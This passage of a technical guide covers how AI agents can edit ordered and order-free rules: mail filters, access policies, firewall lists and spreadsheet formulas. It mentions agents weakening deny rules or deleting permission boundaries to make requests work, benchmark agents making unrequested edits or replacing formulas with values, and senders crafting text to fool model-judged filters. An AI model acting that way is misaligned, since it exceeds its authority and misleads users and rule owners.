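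A replay of past mail can miss collisions. If none of n messages shows one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or one in 1,000 after a replay of 3,000 messages. This bound assumes that future mail resembles past mail. A three-month replay may miss a tax notice that arrives once a year, so the agent should replay at least a year of mail. It should include the archive and Deleted Items, though it can't recover messages that an earlier rule permanently removed.

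### Deletion and forwarding

Most mistakes with mail rules are easy to fix. If the agent files a message in the wrong folder, the user can find it with a search and the agent can move it back. When misfiling is the only risk, the agent should usually make the edit without asking and report what it did.

If a rule deletes a message before the user sees it, the user is unlikely to notice, and Sieve's `discard` must not notify the sender. A forwarded message can't be recalled, and the recipient may be outside the company. In Sieve, `redirect` also cancels the implicit keep, so the user has no copy unless another rule saves the message. The agent should therefore ask the user before adding a rule that deletes or forwards mail if the replay finds messages that also match another rule.

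The replay supplies the distinguishing example. For rule C, the question might be:

> This rule would have deleted 400 messages in the past year. Twelve of them were Dana's team newsletters, most recently "November newsletter". Should I keep mail from Dana?

If the user doesn't answer, the agent can offer a weaker edit that moves mail like the 388 undisputed messages to a folder called "To delete" and leaves Dana's mail alone. The user can empty the folder after a month.

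### Conditions that a model judges

Some newer filters have conditions such as "looks like an invoice", which a model evaluates for each message. The text of such a rule doesn't determine which messages match it, so comparing the text of two rules can't show where they overlap.

*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* studies this problem in a system that sends questions to different language models. A classifier scores each question for each subject, and a rule matches if the score exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, so both rules match. The mathematics rule wins because it has higher priority, although the classifier was much more confident about science. Similarly, a supplier's newsletter about new prices could match both "looks like an invoice" and "looks like a newsletter" in a mailbox.

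How much an agent can calculate depends on the type of condition:

- For exact conditions, such as a sender's address, a solver can find every overlap.
- Some conditions use embeddings, which represent a text as a direction in a space with many dimensions, so that similar texts point in similar directions. A message matches if the cosine of the angle between it and a reference direction exceeds a threshold t. Two such conditions can both match if the angle between their references is less than arccos t₁ + arccos t₂.
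- For a general classifier, the agent can't predict the overlaps without knowing what kind of messages will arrive.

If both thresholds are 0.8, for instance, the limit for embeddings is about 74°, so the conditions overlap whenever the cosine similarity of their references is above 0.28. The overlap may still contain no real messages.

#### Making the categories compete

For embeddings, the paper proposes replacing the separate scores with shares that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the similarity to category i, its share is

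pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

This function is called softmax. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the highest score, and a lower temperature favours it more.

The paper's worked example has similarities of 0.52, 0.89 and 0.31 and a temperature of 0.1. It gives the shares as 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, but dividing the similarities by 0.1 gives 5.2, 8.9 and 3.1, so the correct shares are 0.024, 0.973 and 0.003. No other temperature gives the printed values. The conclusion still holds because only science exceeds 0.5 in both versions.

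A mistake in the proof of the paper's theorem matters more. The theorem covers only the limit as the temperature approaches zero, but the proof also wrongly claims that at higher temperatures, at most one of k shares can exceed 1/k, so that any threshold above 1/k would leave a single winner. Suppose a message has similarities of 0.80 to "invoice", 0.80 to "newsletter" and 0.65 to "personal". At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so two rules match if the threshold is just above 1/3. Only a threshold of at least one half always prevents two rules from matching, because two shares that add up to at most 1 can't both exceed one half. With that threshold, this message matches no category, so the filter also needs a default, such as leaving the message in the inbox.

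Users sometimes want more than one mail rule to act on the same message. If one rule files newsletters and another flags invoices, for example, the user may want both to act on a supplier's price list. The agent should make rules mutually exclusive only if their actions can't sensibly be combined, as with filing and deleting.

#### Testing with real messages

The paper also describes test blocks, in which a policy writer lists sample inputs and the rule each should trigger. The samples are meant to be run through the live models, but the paper's description of the finished software mentions only checks that the named rules exist and the samples aren't empty. The paper doesn't measure how often two conditions match the same input in practice, but it suggests, as future work, a monitor that would estimate this from live traffic.

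An agent can do much the same for a mailbox by replaying past mail through the model and saving the borderline messages as tests. It should rerun these tests whenever the provider updates the model, because an update can change which messages match even if nobody has edited a rule.

Senders can also influence a model's judgement, since they write the text it reads. If a rule forwards whatever "looks like an invoice" to the accounts department, a fraudster only has to write a convincing invoice. An agent should therefore add an exact condition, such as a list of known suppliers, to any rule that uses a model's judgement to forward or delete messages. Messages that pass only the model's test can go to a folder for the user to review.

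## Policy engines, and rewriting rules so that order no longer matters

In many policy engines, a rule's position has no effect. The engine receives a request, such as "may Alice view this photo?", finds the rules that match and combines their results by a stated method. An agent that adds a rule doesn't have to choose where to put it, but still has to find out which existing rules will override the new one and whether the user wants that.

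### Four ways to combine the same two rules

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* introduces Cedar, a language for access rules, with an imaginary photo-sharing service called PhotoFlash. Two of its rules are enough to compare the methods:

- A: permit Jane's friends to view photos in her "trips" album.
- B: forbid everyone to do anything with other people's photos that are tagged "private".

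Alice is Jane's friend and John isn't. The album contains flower.jpg, an ordinary photo, and receipt.jpg, a private one.

In XACML, an older policy language, authors choose the combining method themselves. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), the current standard, includes these four:

- **Deny-overrides:** if any matching rule denies the request, the result is Deny.
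- **Permit-overrides:** if any matching rule permits it, the result is Permit.
- **First-applicable:** the first matching rule decides, as on a router.
- **Only-one-applicable:** if more than one policy applies, the result is an error called Indeterminate. This method combines whole policies, so A and B each need a policy of their own.

| Request | Matching rules | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, A first | Only-one-applicable |
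|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice views flower.jpg | A | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Alice views receipt.jpg | A and B | Deny | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| John views receipt.jpg | B | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| John views flower.jpg | None | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

With B first, first-applicable would deny Alice's request for receipt.jpg.

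Access also depends on the program that enforces the decision. A "permit-biased" program refuses access only if the result is Deny, so it would show John flower.jpg. Under only-one-applicable, it would also show Alice the receipt.

Some of XACML's other methods have misleading names. "Deny-unless-permit" sounds strict, but it grants access if any rule permits it, and deny rules have no effect. If an agent added B to such a policy, nothing would change.

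Order can still matter for side effects. XACML rules can carry obligations, which are instructions to the enforcing program. Under deny-overrides, the engine may evaluate rules in any order, so the obligations it returns can vary even when the decision doesn't. The ordered-deny-overrides variant makes the engine evaluate rules in the order the policy lists them.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the first three methods in the list and drops only-one-applicable.

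### Cedar and AWS: any matching deny wins

Cedar denies any request that matches a forbid rule, even if another rule permits it, and any request that no rule permits. AWS has proved that the order of evaluation never affects Cedar's decisions.

An agent should still check how the surrounding product uses Cedar. NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* says only that forbid overrides permit "by default", and NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* mentions a configured evaluation priority.

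Errors are a more serious problem because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, according to its security guide. If B referred to an attribute that receipt.jpg lacked, Cedar would skip B, and A would give Alice access. XACML's deny-overrides is more conservative and returns Indeterminate if a deny rule causes an error and a permit rule matches. Cedar's validator can catch misspelled attributes and unchecked optional ones if there is a schema, which lists the types and attributes that rules may use. An agent should run the validator before adding a forbid.

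In IAM, the permission system of Amazon's cloud, several layers of policy apply to one request. AWS (2025) explains that a matching deny in any layer is final. Without one, the request still needs an allow, and AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how the layers combine:

- Policies attached to a user and policies attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, generally add up. Within one account, an allow in either is usually enough.
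- Permissions boundaries and organisation-wide policies set limits. A user's own policy can't grant anything that these don't also allow.

An agent that edits only one layer can therefore fail to grant access or fail to remove it. Suppose a user asks it to let Ben read a folder. Adding an allow to Ben's policy works if the only problem was that nothing allowed the request, but not if his boundary leaves the folder out. Deleting the boundary to make the request work would be worse, because it would also activate every other permission the boundary had blocked. If the user later asks the agent to remove Ben's access, deleting the allow from his policy won't be enough if the folder's own policy also grants him access.

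The agent may not be able to see all the layers, because reading organisation-wide policies requires extra permissions. AWS tells people who need those policies changed to contact their organisation's administrator.

### Open Policy Agent: conflicting values are errors

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine whose rules assign values to names. OPA's *Policy Language* explains that a "complete" rule can have only one value at a time. In its example, power users get 32 GB of memory and restricted users get 4 GB, but Bob is on both lists. OPA returns an error for Bob instead of choosing a value.

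In OPA, several rules named `allow` don't conflict if they all produce `true`, so any one of them is enough to allow a request. A `deny` rule blocks a request only if another rule or the calling program checks it, so an agent used to Cedar could write one that does nothing.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) finds some conflicts when it compiles the rules, but others appear only when a particular input arrives. OPA's *eval_conflict_error* gives an example in which one rule takes a user's first name from its own field and another takes it from the full name. The two results usually match, so the policy could work for years, but it fails when a user has the first name "Johan" and the full name "John Doe". An agent that adds such a rule can't rely on a few successful tests to rule out a conflict.

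The documentation recommends making the conditions mutually exclusive. For Bob, the agent could add "and not a restricted user" to the 32 GB rule, which gives him 4 GB, or "and not a power user" to the 4 GB rule, which gives him 32 GB. Either edit removes the error, so the agent has to find out which one the user wants.

OPA also has `else` chains, which stop at the first match. The documentation suggests them for policies ported from an order-sensitive system such as iptables, but advises using them sparingly because they make rules depend on one another. An agent that adds a rule to such a chain must place it as carefully as it would on a router.

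### Kubernetes: layers, priorities and ties

Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of machines, uses both layers and priority numbers. The teams that own the programs write ordinary network policies, which can only add permissions, so their order doesn't matter. Administrators can also write cluster-wide policies, which can deny traffic.

According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, the Admin tier, which developers can't override, comes first, followed by ordinary policies and then a Baseline tier. Within a tier, policies with lower numbers take precedence, and within each policy, the first matching rule applies. If two policies in the same tier have the same number and match the same connection, the result is undefined, and a product may apply either. An agent that copies an existing policy should therefore give the copy a different number.

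Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* shows an Admin policy with priority 10 that isolates a sensitive part of a cluster. If the team there asks an agent to let a monitoring program in, an ordinary policy won't work. An Admin policy with priority 5 would let it in, but the team couldn't restrict that access later with its own policies, so only an administrator should make that change.

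The format has also changed recently. In Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* (2025), a single ClusterNetworkPolicy with a tier field replaces two older policy types. A model trained on earlier documentation may still write the old types.

### When a deny defeats the request

Suppose Jane asks an agent to "let Alice see receipt.jpg". A already permits Alice's request, but B blocks it, so the obvious edit, a new permit for Alice, would not change the outcome. If the agent keeps editing until the request works, it may weaken B.

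| Request | Now | New permit for Alice | Delete B | Remove the "private" tag | Exception in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice views receipt.jpg | Deny | Deny | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Another of Jane's friends views receipt.jpg | Deny | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Someone views another user's private photo in an album shared with them | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| John views receipt.jpg | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

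Deleting B allows access to every private photo that a permit covers. In XACML, switching from deny-overrides to permit-overrides would do the same. A combining method applies to every rule in a policy, so an agent shouldn't change it to fix one case.

Removing the tag lets all of Jane's friends see the receipt. This changes the data but not the rules, so comparing the old and new rules would show no difference.

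Only the exception does what Jane asked and nothing more. In Cedar, the agent would add this clause to B:

```
unless {
  principal == User::"alice" &&
  action == Action::"viewPhoto" &&
  resource == Photo::"receipt.jpg"
}
```

Jane's intent may still be unclear. If the album contains other private photos from the same trip, she may want Alice to see those too. The agent can compare the possible exceptions, just as it compares placements for a firewall rule, then pick one of the other photos and ask Jane whether Alice should see it.

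Jane also doesn't own B. PhotoFlash wrote it to override users' permissions, partly because users sometimes share private photos by accident. So the agent should send PhotoFlash the proposed exception, along with the requests whose outcomes it would change. PhotoFlash may refuse, or it may prefer a general exception for anyone a photo's owner has named individually.

In a first-match list, an agent could have put Jane's permit above B without editing B. Under deny-overrides, it has to edit the deny rule itself, which makes it harder to bypass that rule's owner unnoticed.

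### Redesigning an ordered list

An organisation could also rewrite its ordered lists so that position no longer matters. In 2004 Mohamed Gouda and Alex Liu proposed the firewall decision diagram for this purpose. It tests one field of a packet at a time, such as the source address, and branches on the value. The branches at each point must not overlap and must together cover every possible value, so each packet follows exactly one path to a decision.

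Here are the paths for TCP traffic in the SSH example, after the user has chosen to open only the ordinary servers:

| Source | Destination | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 | Any | Any | Deny |
| Any other | Outside 10.0.5.0/24 | Any | Deny |
| Any other | 10.0.5.0/25 (ordinary servers) | 22 or 443 | Permit |
| Any other | 10.0.5.0/25 (ordinary servers) | Any other | Deny |
| Any other | 10.0.5.128/25 (databases) | 443 | Permit |
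| Any other | 10.0.5.128/25 (databases) | Any other | Deny |

The rows can go in any order. The databases have their own rows, so an agent can open SSH to them only by editing one of those rows, not by misplacing a permit.

#### Longer lists

Many routers can't express "any other source" in one rule, so covering everything outside 203.0.113.0/24 takes 24 separate address blocks. Even if the company relies on the router's default deny and writes only permits, it needs 48 non-overlapping rules, 24 for web traffic to all the servers and 24 for SSH to the ordinary ones. The ordered list needs only five. In iptables, which can match "not this block", two permits are enough.

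The diagrams can also grow large. Suppose a list has n rules, each covering one range in every field, and the last rule covers everything. The rules then cut each field into at most 2n − 1 pieces, so a diagram with d fields has at most (2n − 1)ᵈ paths. For 100 rules and five fields, that is about 3 × 10¹¹ paths. Diagrams for real lists should have far fewer, because many of the rules share the same few address blocks.

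Gouda and Liu solved the length problem by having a program turn the diagram into a compact first-match list. People then edit the diagram, and the program orders the rules. But this works only if nobody edits the generated list directly. An agent that finds such a list on a router should look for the source diagram before changing the list.

#### Rejecting overlaps

A language could instead reject overlapping rules before they take effect. This is possible if a tool can compare the conditions exactly, as with address ranges and ports, but not if the overlap depends on data that changes later, such as OPA's list of restricted users. A ban on all overlaps would also exclude useful exceptions, such as a permit for one machine above a general deny. Authors would have to write each exception into the general rule, and a rule with 30 exceptions is hard to read.

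#### The risk of migration

Rewriting a list is itself a large edit. An exact comparison of the old and new lists can catch mistakes such as the wrongly merged address blocks in the Batfish example, but it can't show whether the old behaviour was intended. For example, the SSH list permits web connections to the databases, perhaps by accident. It is safest to reproduce the old behaviour exactly, including any accidents, and correct those afterwards in separate edits. Staff also have to learn to read the new form, and comments beside the old rules are easy to lose.

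Careful editing takes less work and is safer when adding a single rule. Redesign makes more sense for a list that people change often and that has many partial overlaps. A redesign should always be a separate project with the owner's approval, and an agent asked to "allow SSH" shouldn't start one.

### Models that write policies under a verifier

Order-free languages are well suited to automatic checking, and researchers have begun to combine them with language models. A service in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for AI agents, turns plain-language instructions into Cedar rules and checks the rules for general faults, such as conflicts. These checks can't show whether the rules match what the organisation wanted.

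Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, present a system that first builds a precise target from the written requirements and then checks the policy against it:

1. A model proposes a schema, unless the application already has one.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence affects and writes each requirement as a small Cedar condition. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
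3. AutoCedar calculates a "floor", the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the most that it may allow.
4. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it for every possible request.
5. If a check fails, the model learns whether to loosen or tighten the policy, usually with an example, and tries again. By default it gets up to 20 attempts, and it can't change the target.

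If L is the set of requests in the floor, P the set that the policy allows and U the set that the ceiling allows, the condition is

L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

In one example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a finished policy to test the checks. The compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar prompted the model to tighten the policy.

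If one requirement allows what another denies, AutoCedar sends the conflict back for review. Cedar on its own would apply the deny, and people might not notice that the requirements disagreed.

Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct generation by the same model, GPT-6-Luna, in two tests. The first used 200 cases with reference policies, and the second used 316 access requests drawn from three sets of real requirements.

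| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests that the generated schema could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Expressible requests decided correctly | 268 | 109 |

The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one set of healthcare requirements, where direct generation got only 51 of 189 requests right. On the other two sets it got 58 of 64 right, while AutoCedar got all 89 of its requests right.

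A separate ablation tested how much feedback helps, using 100 tasks with ready-made targets. GPT-5.5 solved 85 with one attempt each, given only the schema and description. With repeated attempts and the verifier's ordinary messages it solved 94, and with AutoCedar's full feedback it solved all 100.

The failures in the 200-case test are more informative for an agent that edits rules. AutoCedar finished 197 policies that all passed their own checks, but 19 differed from the reference. In all 19, the target was wrong. In 17, the floor included requests that the reference denied, so the verifier approved policies that gave too much access.

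A language model wrote the test descriptions from exact specifications, which made them unusually explicit, so real requirements may cause more such errors. The study didn't test how well human reviewers catch mistakes in the target.

An agent could use the same method for Jane's request. The floor and the ceiling would both be everything that the old policy allowed, plus Alice's view of receipt.jpg. A new permit for Alice would fall short of the floor, deleting B would exceed the ceiling, and the narrow exception would satisfy both. With only a floor, the agent would learn that the policy was too strict, but deleting B would pass every check.

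## Spreadsheet formulas and formatting rules

A spreadsheet formula that chooses a discount or a tax rate often contains a small first-match list. The whole list may be in one cell, with copies in hundreds of rows below. In a spreadsheet, "order" can mean the order of the tests inside a formula, the order of the conditional formatting rules, or the order in which the program calculates cells.

### Tests inside a formula

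Excel's IFS function takes pairs of tests and values and returns the value for the first test that is true, according to Microsoft's *IFS function*. A nested IF formula works the same way if each further IF is in the previous one's "value if false" argument. In a training example from Microsoft, the commission is 2% on sales from 5,000 and 5% on sales from 10,000. The formula tests for 10,000 first. If it tested for 5,000 first, someone who sold 12,000 would get only 2%.

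If no test is true, IFS returns the error #N/A. Exceljet explains that the standard way to avoid this is to end the list with TRUE and a default value. Any test an agent adds after that TRUE has no effect.

Lookups can depend on order too. An exact-match lookup normally returns the first matching row, so if a customer appears twice in a table of rates, sorting the table can change the price even if no formula changes. XLOOKUP can also search from the bottom up, so the agent has to check that setting.

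### Conditional formatting

Conditional formatting changes the look of cells according to rules. *CORNET* (2022), which presents a tool that learns such rules from examples, found them in 18% of the spreadsheets in its collection. Excel applies the rules from top to bottom but doesn't stop at the first match. Excelguru's *Understanding How Conditional Formatting Rules Are Applied* explains that a later rule can still format anything that earlier rules have left unformatted. Several rules can affect one cell, just as several mail rules can act on one message.

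For example, one rule might give orders of 5,000 or more a green fill, and another might give loyal customers' orders a yellow fill and bold text. A loyal customer's order of 6,000 is bold whichever rule comes first, and the higher rule determines the fill. If the green rule comes first and has "Stop If True" switched on, the order is green but not bold.

Microsoft documents that Stop If True is on by default when a program creates a "Top 10" rule and off when a person creates one in Excel's interface. An agent that adds such a rule through code could accidentally stop the rules below it from applying, so it should always set the option explicitly. It should also list the rules for the whole worksheet, because Excel's rules manager may show only those for the current selection.

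### Calculation order

A formula's position normally has no effect on its result. Decision Models' *Excel Calculation Process* explains that Excel follows the references between cells rather than calculating by row or column. If B10 uses D200, Excel calculates D200 first.

Circular references, in which a formula depends on its own cell directly or through others, are the exception. Excel can calculate them only with iterative calculation switched on. It then recalculates the loop until it reaches a maximum number of iterations or the results change by less than a set amount. Ablebits' *Excel calculations* shows where to find both settings.

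Suppose an agent makes a discount depend on the total after discount, with 12% off totals of at least 5,000 and 5% off totals of at least 1,000. An order of 5,500 gets 12% off, which reduces it to 4,840. That total qualifies for only 5% off, so it rises to 5,225, which qualifies for 12% again. The total keeps alternating between 4,840 and 5,225, and the amount in the cell depends on when Excel stops calculating. According to Better Solutions, Excel calculates circular references sheet by sheet, so moving part of a loop to another sheet might also change the result. The agent can avoid these problems by basing the discount on the total before discount.

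Excel also applies the operators within a formula in a set order. Microsoft's *Calculation operators and precedence in Excel* puts negation before exponentiation, so `=-2^2` gives 4. In `=0-2^2` the minus sign means subtraction, so the result is −4. In the forum thread *Excel wrong calculation*, a user reports that Python and Matlab give 0 for −5² + 25, while Excel gives 50. An agent that recalculates a workbook in Python has to translate such formulas carefully.

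### Where the loyalty discount goes

In this example, column B holds the order total, column C says "Yes" for loyal customers, and D2 calculates the discount:

```
=IFS(B2>=5000, 12%, B2>=1000, 5%, TRUE, 0%)
```

The user asks an agent to "give loyal customers 10%". The new test, `C2="Yes"`, could go in four positions. The user might also mean that loyal customers get the 10% on top of any other discount. The table shows what three loyal customers would get.

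| Reading | Order of 6,000 | Order of 2,000 | Order of 500 | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 12% | 5% | 0% | 820 |
| New test first | 10% | 10% | 10% | 850 |
| Between the 5,000 and 1,000 tests | 12% | 10% | 10% | 970 |
| Between the 1,000 test and TRUE | 12% | 5% | 10% | 870 |
| After TRUE | 12% | 5% | 0% | 820 |
| Discounts add up | 22% | 15% | 10% | 1,670 |

Putting the new test after TRUE has no effect, so the agent can rule out that position. The other four positions all fit the request. If the new test goes first, a loyal customer pays 5,400 for an order that costs everyone else 5,280. That position is therefore less likely to be the intended one, but the company may have agreed a flat 10% discount with these customers.

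IFS returns only one value, so changing the order of the rules can't combine the discounts. The agent would have to add a second term to the formula. It would also have to find out whether "on top" means 22% off the original price or 10% off what remains after the 12% discount, which comes to 20.8% in total.

The user may instead want loyal customers to get whichever discount is higher. Putting the new test between the 5,000 and 1,000 tests does that in this formula, but only because the rates fall from top to bottom. The formula uses the first test that passes, so loyal customers get the higher rate only if the tests above the new one give at least 10% and those below it give at most 10%.

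Now put a test at the top that gives 3% on clearance goods. A loyal customer who buys clearance goods should get 10%, so the loyalty test has to go above the clearance test. But a loyal customer with an ordinary order of 6,000 should keep 12%, so the loyalty test has to go below the 5,000 test, which is itself below the clearance test. No position satisfies both. Even in the original formula, the middle position would stop working if the company raised the loyalty rate to 15%, because large orders would still get 12%. A formula that compares the two discounts works in all these cases:

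```
=MAX(IFS(B2>=5000, 12%, B2>=1000, 5%, TRUE, 0%),
     IF(C2="Yes", 10%, 0%))
```

### From the formula to a question

The agent has to turn the formula into an ordered list of tests before it can compare readings. *Automated Refactoring of Nested-IF Formulae in Spreadsheets* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes how to parse a formula into a tree in which each IF has a condition, a true branch and a false branch. The agent can get the list by following the false branches. When an IF is inside a true branch, its tests apply only if the outer condition also holds.

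Doing this by eye is risky. Zhang and colleagues found 27.7 million nested IF formulas in about 68,000 spreadsheets from one large company. About 12% had more than five levels, and the deepest had 48.

Their program also removes branches that can never run, which it finds by looking for a condition that appears twice or alongside its opposite. This check would miss a shadowed test such as "from 5,000" below "from 1,000", because the two conditions are different. The agent should also compare the number ranges, as it would compare port ranges on a firewall.

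Next, the agent should test values at the boundaries, here 999.99, 1,000, 4,999.99 and 5,000, along with blanks and text. When Excel compares text with a number, it treats the text as larger, so an order of 800 stored as text passes the 5,000 test and gets 12% off. The agent should report any such row separately, since the user didn't ask for a correction.

The agent can then make a copy of the workbook for each reading and recalculate it. Excel usually recalculates only the cells that depend on a change, so the agent should force a full calculation in every copy to keep out-of-date values from distorting the comparison. Decision Models' *Excel Calculation Methods* describes how to do this. Functions such as TODAY and RAND can also produce differences unrelated to the edit.

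The four readings may give the same discounts on current data, for example if all loyal customers' orders so far are below 1,000. The agent should therefore add made-up orders to the copies to show where the readings differ. Correct results can hide a mistake. In *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), an agent added up the wrong range of quarters in a financial model but still reached the expected figure, because the quarterly values were so close.

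Totals can hide differences too. If the order of 2,000 were 2,400 instead, putting the new test first or just above TRUE would give the same total discount of 890, although two of the three customers would pay different amounts. The agent should therefore show the user individual orders as distinguishing examples, with the totals beside them:

> How should the 10% for loyal customers work with the discount for large orders?
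>
> a. It replaces that discount: 10% on an order of 6,000 and 10% on 2,000.
>
> b. They get the higher of the two: 12% and 10%.
>
> c. It applies only if they get no other discount: 12% and 5%.
>
> d. They get both: 22% and 15%.

### Dependent cells and copies that have drifted apart

The discount affects other cells, such as the invoice total, the tax and the month's revenue. Some of these may have thresholds of their own. Under the commission rates in Microsoft's example, a salesperson with sales of 10,050 after discounts earns a commission of 502.50. If a loyal customer's discount on an order of 2,000 rises from 5% to 10%, the sales fall to 9,950 and the commission drops to 199.

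The user should see such effects before approving the edit. After the edit, every changed value should be either a discount the user agreed to change or the result of a formula that depends on one. Any other change is collateral. In its guidance for spreadsheet agents, *DUET* (2026) treats collateral changes as defects even if the requested change is correct.

Agents sometimes change a rule without updating the results that depend on it. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three commercial systems on edits to office files. In one task, flights at least 15 minutes late had to count as delayed. The agent updated the rule, but the summary and timeline still listed a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time. In another task, an agent reportedly replaced an AVERAGE formula with its current result. The number was correct, but it would no longer update when the source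 data changed.

Copied formulas cause a further problem because people overwrite or adjust some of them over the years. In R1C1 notation, which gives references relative to the formula's own cell, `B2` in D2 and `B3` in D3 both become `RC[-2]`. Zhang and colleagues grouped copied formulas this way, since exact copies look identical. An agent can use the same grouping to find the cells that differ.

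Suppose 480 of 500 discount cells contain the same formula, 15 use an older threshold of 4,000, and five contain a typed 15%. The agent should update the 480 and ask about the other 20. Filling the new formula down the whole column would erase the typed rates, which may be negotiated deals. If the agent skips the 20 exceptions without asking, loyal customers in those rows may miss out on their discount.

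### What the benchmarks measure

Agents have had particular trouble fixing errors in existing workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested them on 100 workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, in which financial experts had planted errors, without telling them what the errors were or where to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the affected cells but fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks. A single unwanted change elsewhere was enough to fail a task. An automated analysis attributed most of the model's failures across the whole benchmark to inspecting the workbook too little and editing the wrong cells.

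Newer models may do considerably better. The benchmark's planted errors included double counting and incorrect references, but it doesn't report separately on tests in the wrong order. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha, Aboah Boateng and colleagues, 2025) doesn't cover such mistakes either, because its 618 samples are formulas that fail to run. A discount formula with its tests in the wrong order runs normally and returns a plausible percentage.

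In more recent results from Wu and Wu (September 2026), OpenAI's Codex made every requested change in 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. None of the three systems passed all the checks on any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a workbook, a presentation and a document. The benchmark's checks were sometimes too strict. In one task of medium difficulty, a check rejected an exact figure because the reference answer was rounded.

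None of these benchmarks is designed to test precedence, and they hardly test whether agents ask for clarification. Reviewers for *SpreadsheetBench 2* made sure that each task had only one solution. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the instructions in the original SpreadsheetBench, which contains 912 forum questions, were well specified. Only eight of Wu and Wu's 170 tasks require the agent to ask, and it then receives a fixed reply.

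In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants noticed an agent's unstated decisions only after it had carried them out. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues compared an Excel agent that started work at once with a version that first asked questions and proposed a plan. The 24 participants answered 88 of the planning version's 99 questions. They expressed 14% of their requirements only after seeing the edited workbook when using the planning version, compared with 41% when using the version that started at once.

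However, the finished workbooks were similar, and planning took slightly longer, at 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. The participants were making budgets and schedules or choosing films and holidays, tasks with many acceptable results. A question about the loyalty discount could matter more, because the answer changes what customers pay. If a participant didn't answer a question, the agent stated its assumption in the plan instead of asking again. For the discount, the plan could say "loyal customers keep 12% on orders from 5,000".

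*TabClaw* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that asks the user to clarify only when different interpretations would lead to meaningfully different analyses. This is close to the placement test, but the agent looks for those interpretations in the user's question and the structure of the tables. In the discount example, the column names don't show that large orders already get 12%, so an agent also has to read the formula.

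## Testing whether an agent handles precedence correctly

The spreadsheet benchmarks hardly test precedence, and the network benchmarks test it only slightly better, so anyone checking whether an agent places rules correctly has to build a test. Most of the parts already exist. The placement test identifies ambiguous requests, and an exact comparison of two lists shows whether the result is right.

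### Building the tasks

A program generates the rule lists from random address blocks, ports and actions, and works out which existing rules each new rule would conflict with. Random lists can be unrealistic, so the program should keep a selection whose overlap counts match those of rule lists from real networks.

Each task also needs a hidden intent, which specifies how the imaginary user wants the list to treat every packet and is never shown to the agent. Three behaviours fit the request "allow SSH to the servers in 10.0.5.0/24", so the test should include the task three times, with a different behaviour as the hidden intent each time. If the user always wanted the databases closed, an agent could get full marks by always putting N between rules 3 and 4 without asking. With all three intents, an agent that always makes the same edit is right at most once.

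The program then writes matched versions of the task.

| Version | Request | Rule list | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Allow SSH to the servers in 10.0.5.0/24" | The original four rules | Ask, then edit |
| Settled by the wording | The same, plus "but keep the databases and the blocked range closed" | The original four rules | Edit without asking |
| Overlap without effect | The same as in the open version | Rules 1 and 3 permit traffic instead of denying it | Edit without asking |

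In the last version, N still overlaps rules 1 and 3, but all three permit the traffic. N conflicts only with rule 4, and the request settles that conflict. The request is the same as in the open version, so an agent that relies on the wording alone to decide whether to ask will get one of the two versions wrong.

The program can use the placement test to label each task as ambiguous or clear. For each ambiguous task, it should save an example of traffic that the remaining behaviours treat differently, so that anyone can check the label. People should review any task in which a comment or ticket settles the placement. Some tasks should also have an intent, like the contractor's, that no single position can produce.

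### A user who answers only from the hidden intent

If a language model plays the user and has access to the hidden intent, it may reveal more than the agent asked for. It is safer to have a model without access to the intent translate the agent's question into a set of packets, and an ordinary program look up how the intent treats them. The program answers "yes", "no" or "only some of them". If the agent asks which position the rule should have, the simulated user replies that it doesn't know the list.

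*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for coding and database tasks. A fixed version of Llama 3.3 compares each question the agent asks with a register of the information missing from the task. The agent receives the stored answer if its question targets one of the gaps, and the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

### Five scores

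When the agent has finished, a program compares the final list with the hidden intent for every possible packet. It can then calculate:

- **Asking when needed:** the share of ambiguous tasks in which the agent asked a needed question before editing.
- **Needed questions:** the share of all its questions that were needed. A question is needed if the behaviours that still fit the request would lead to different answers.
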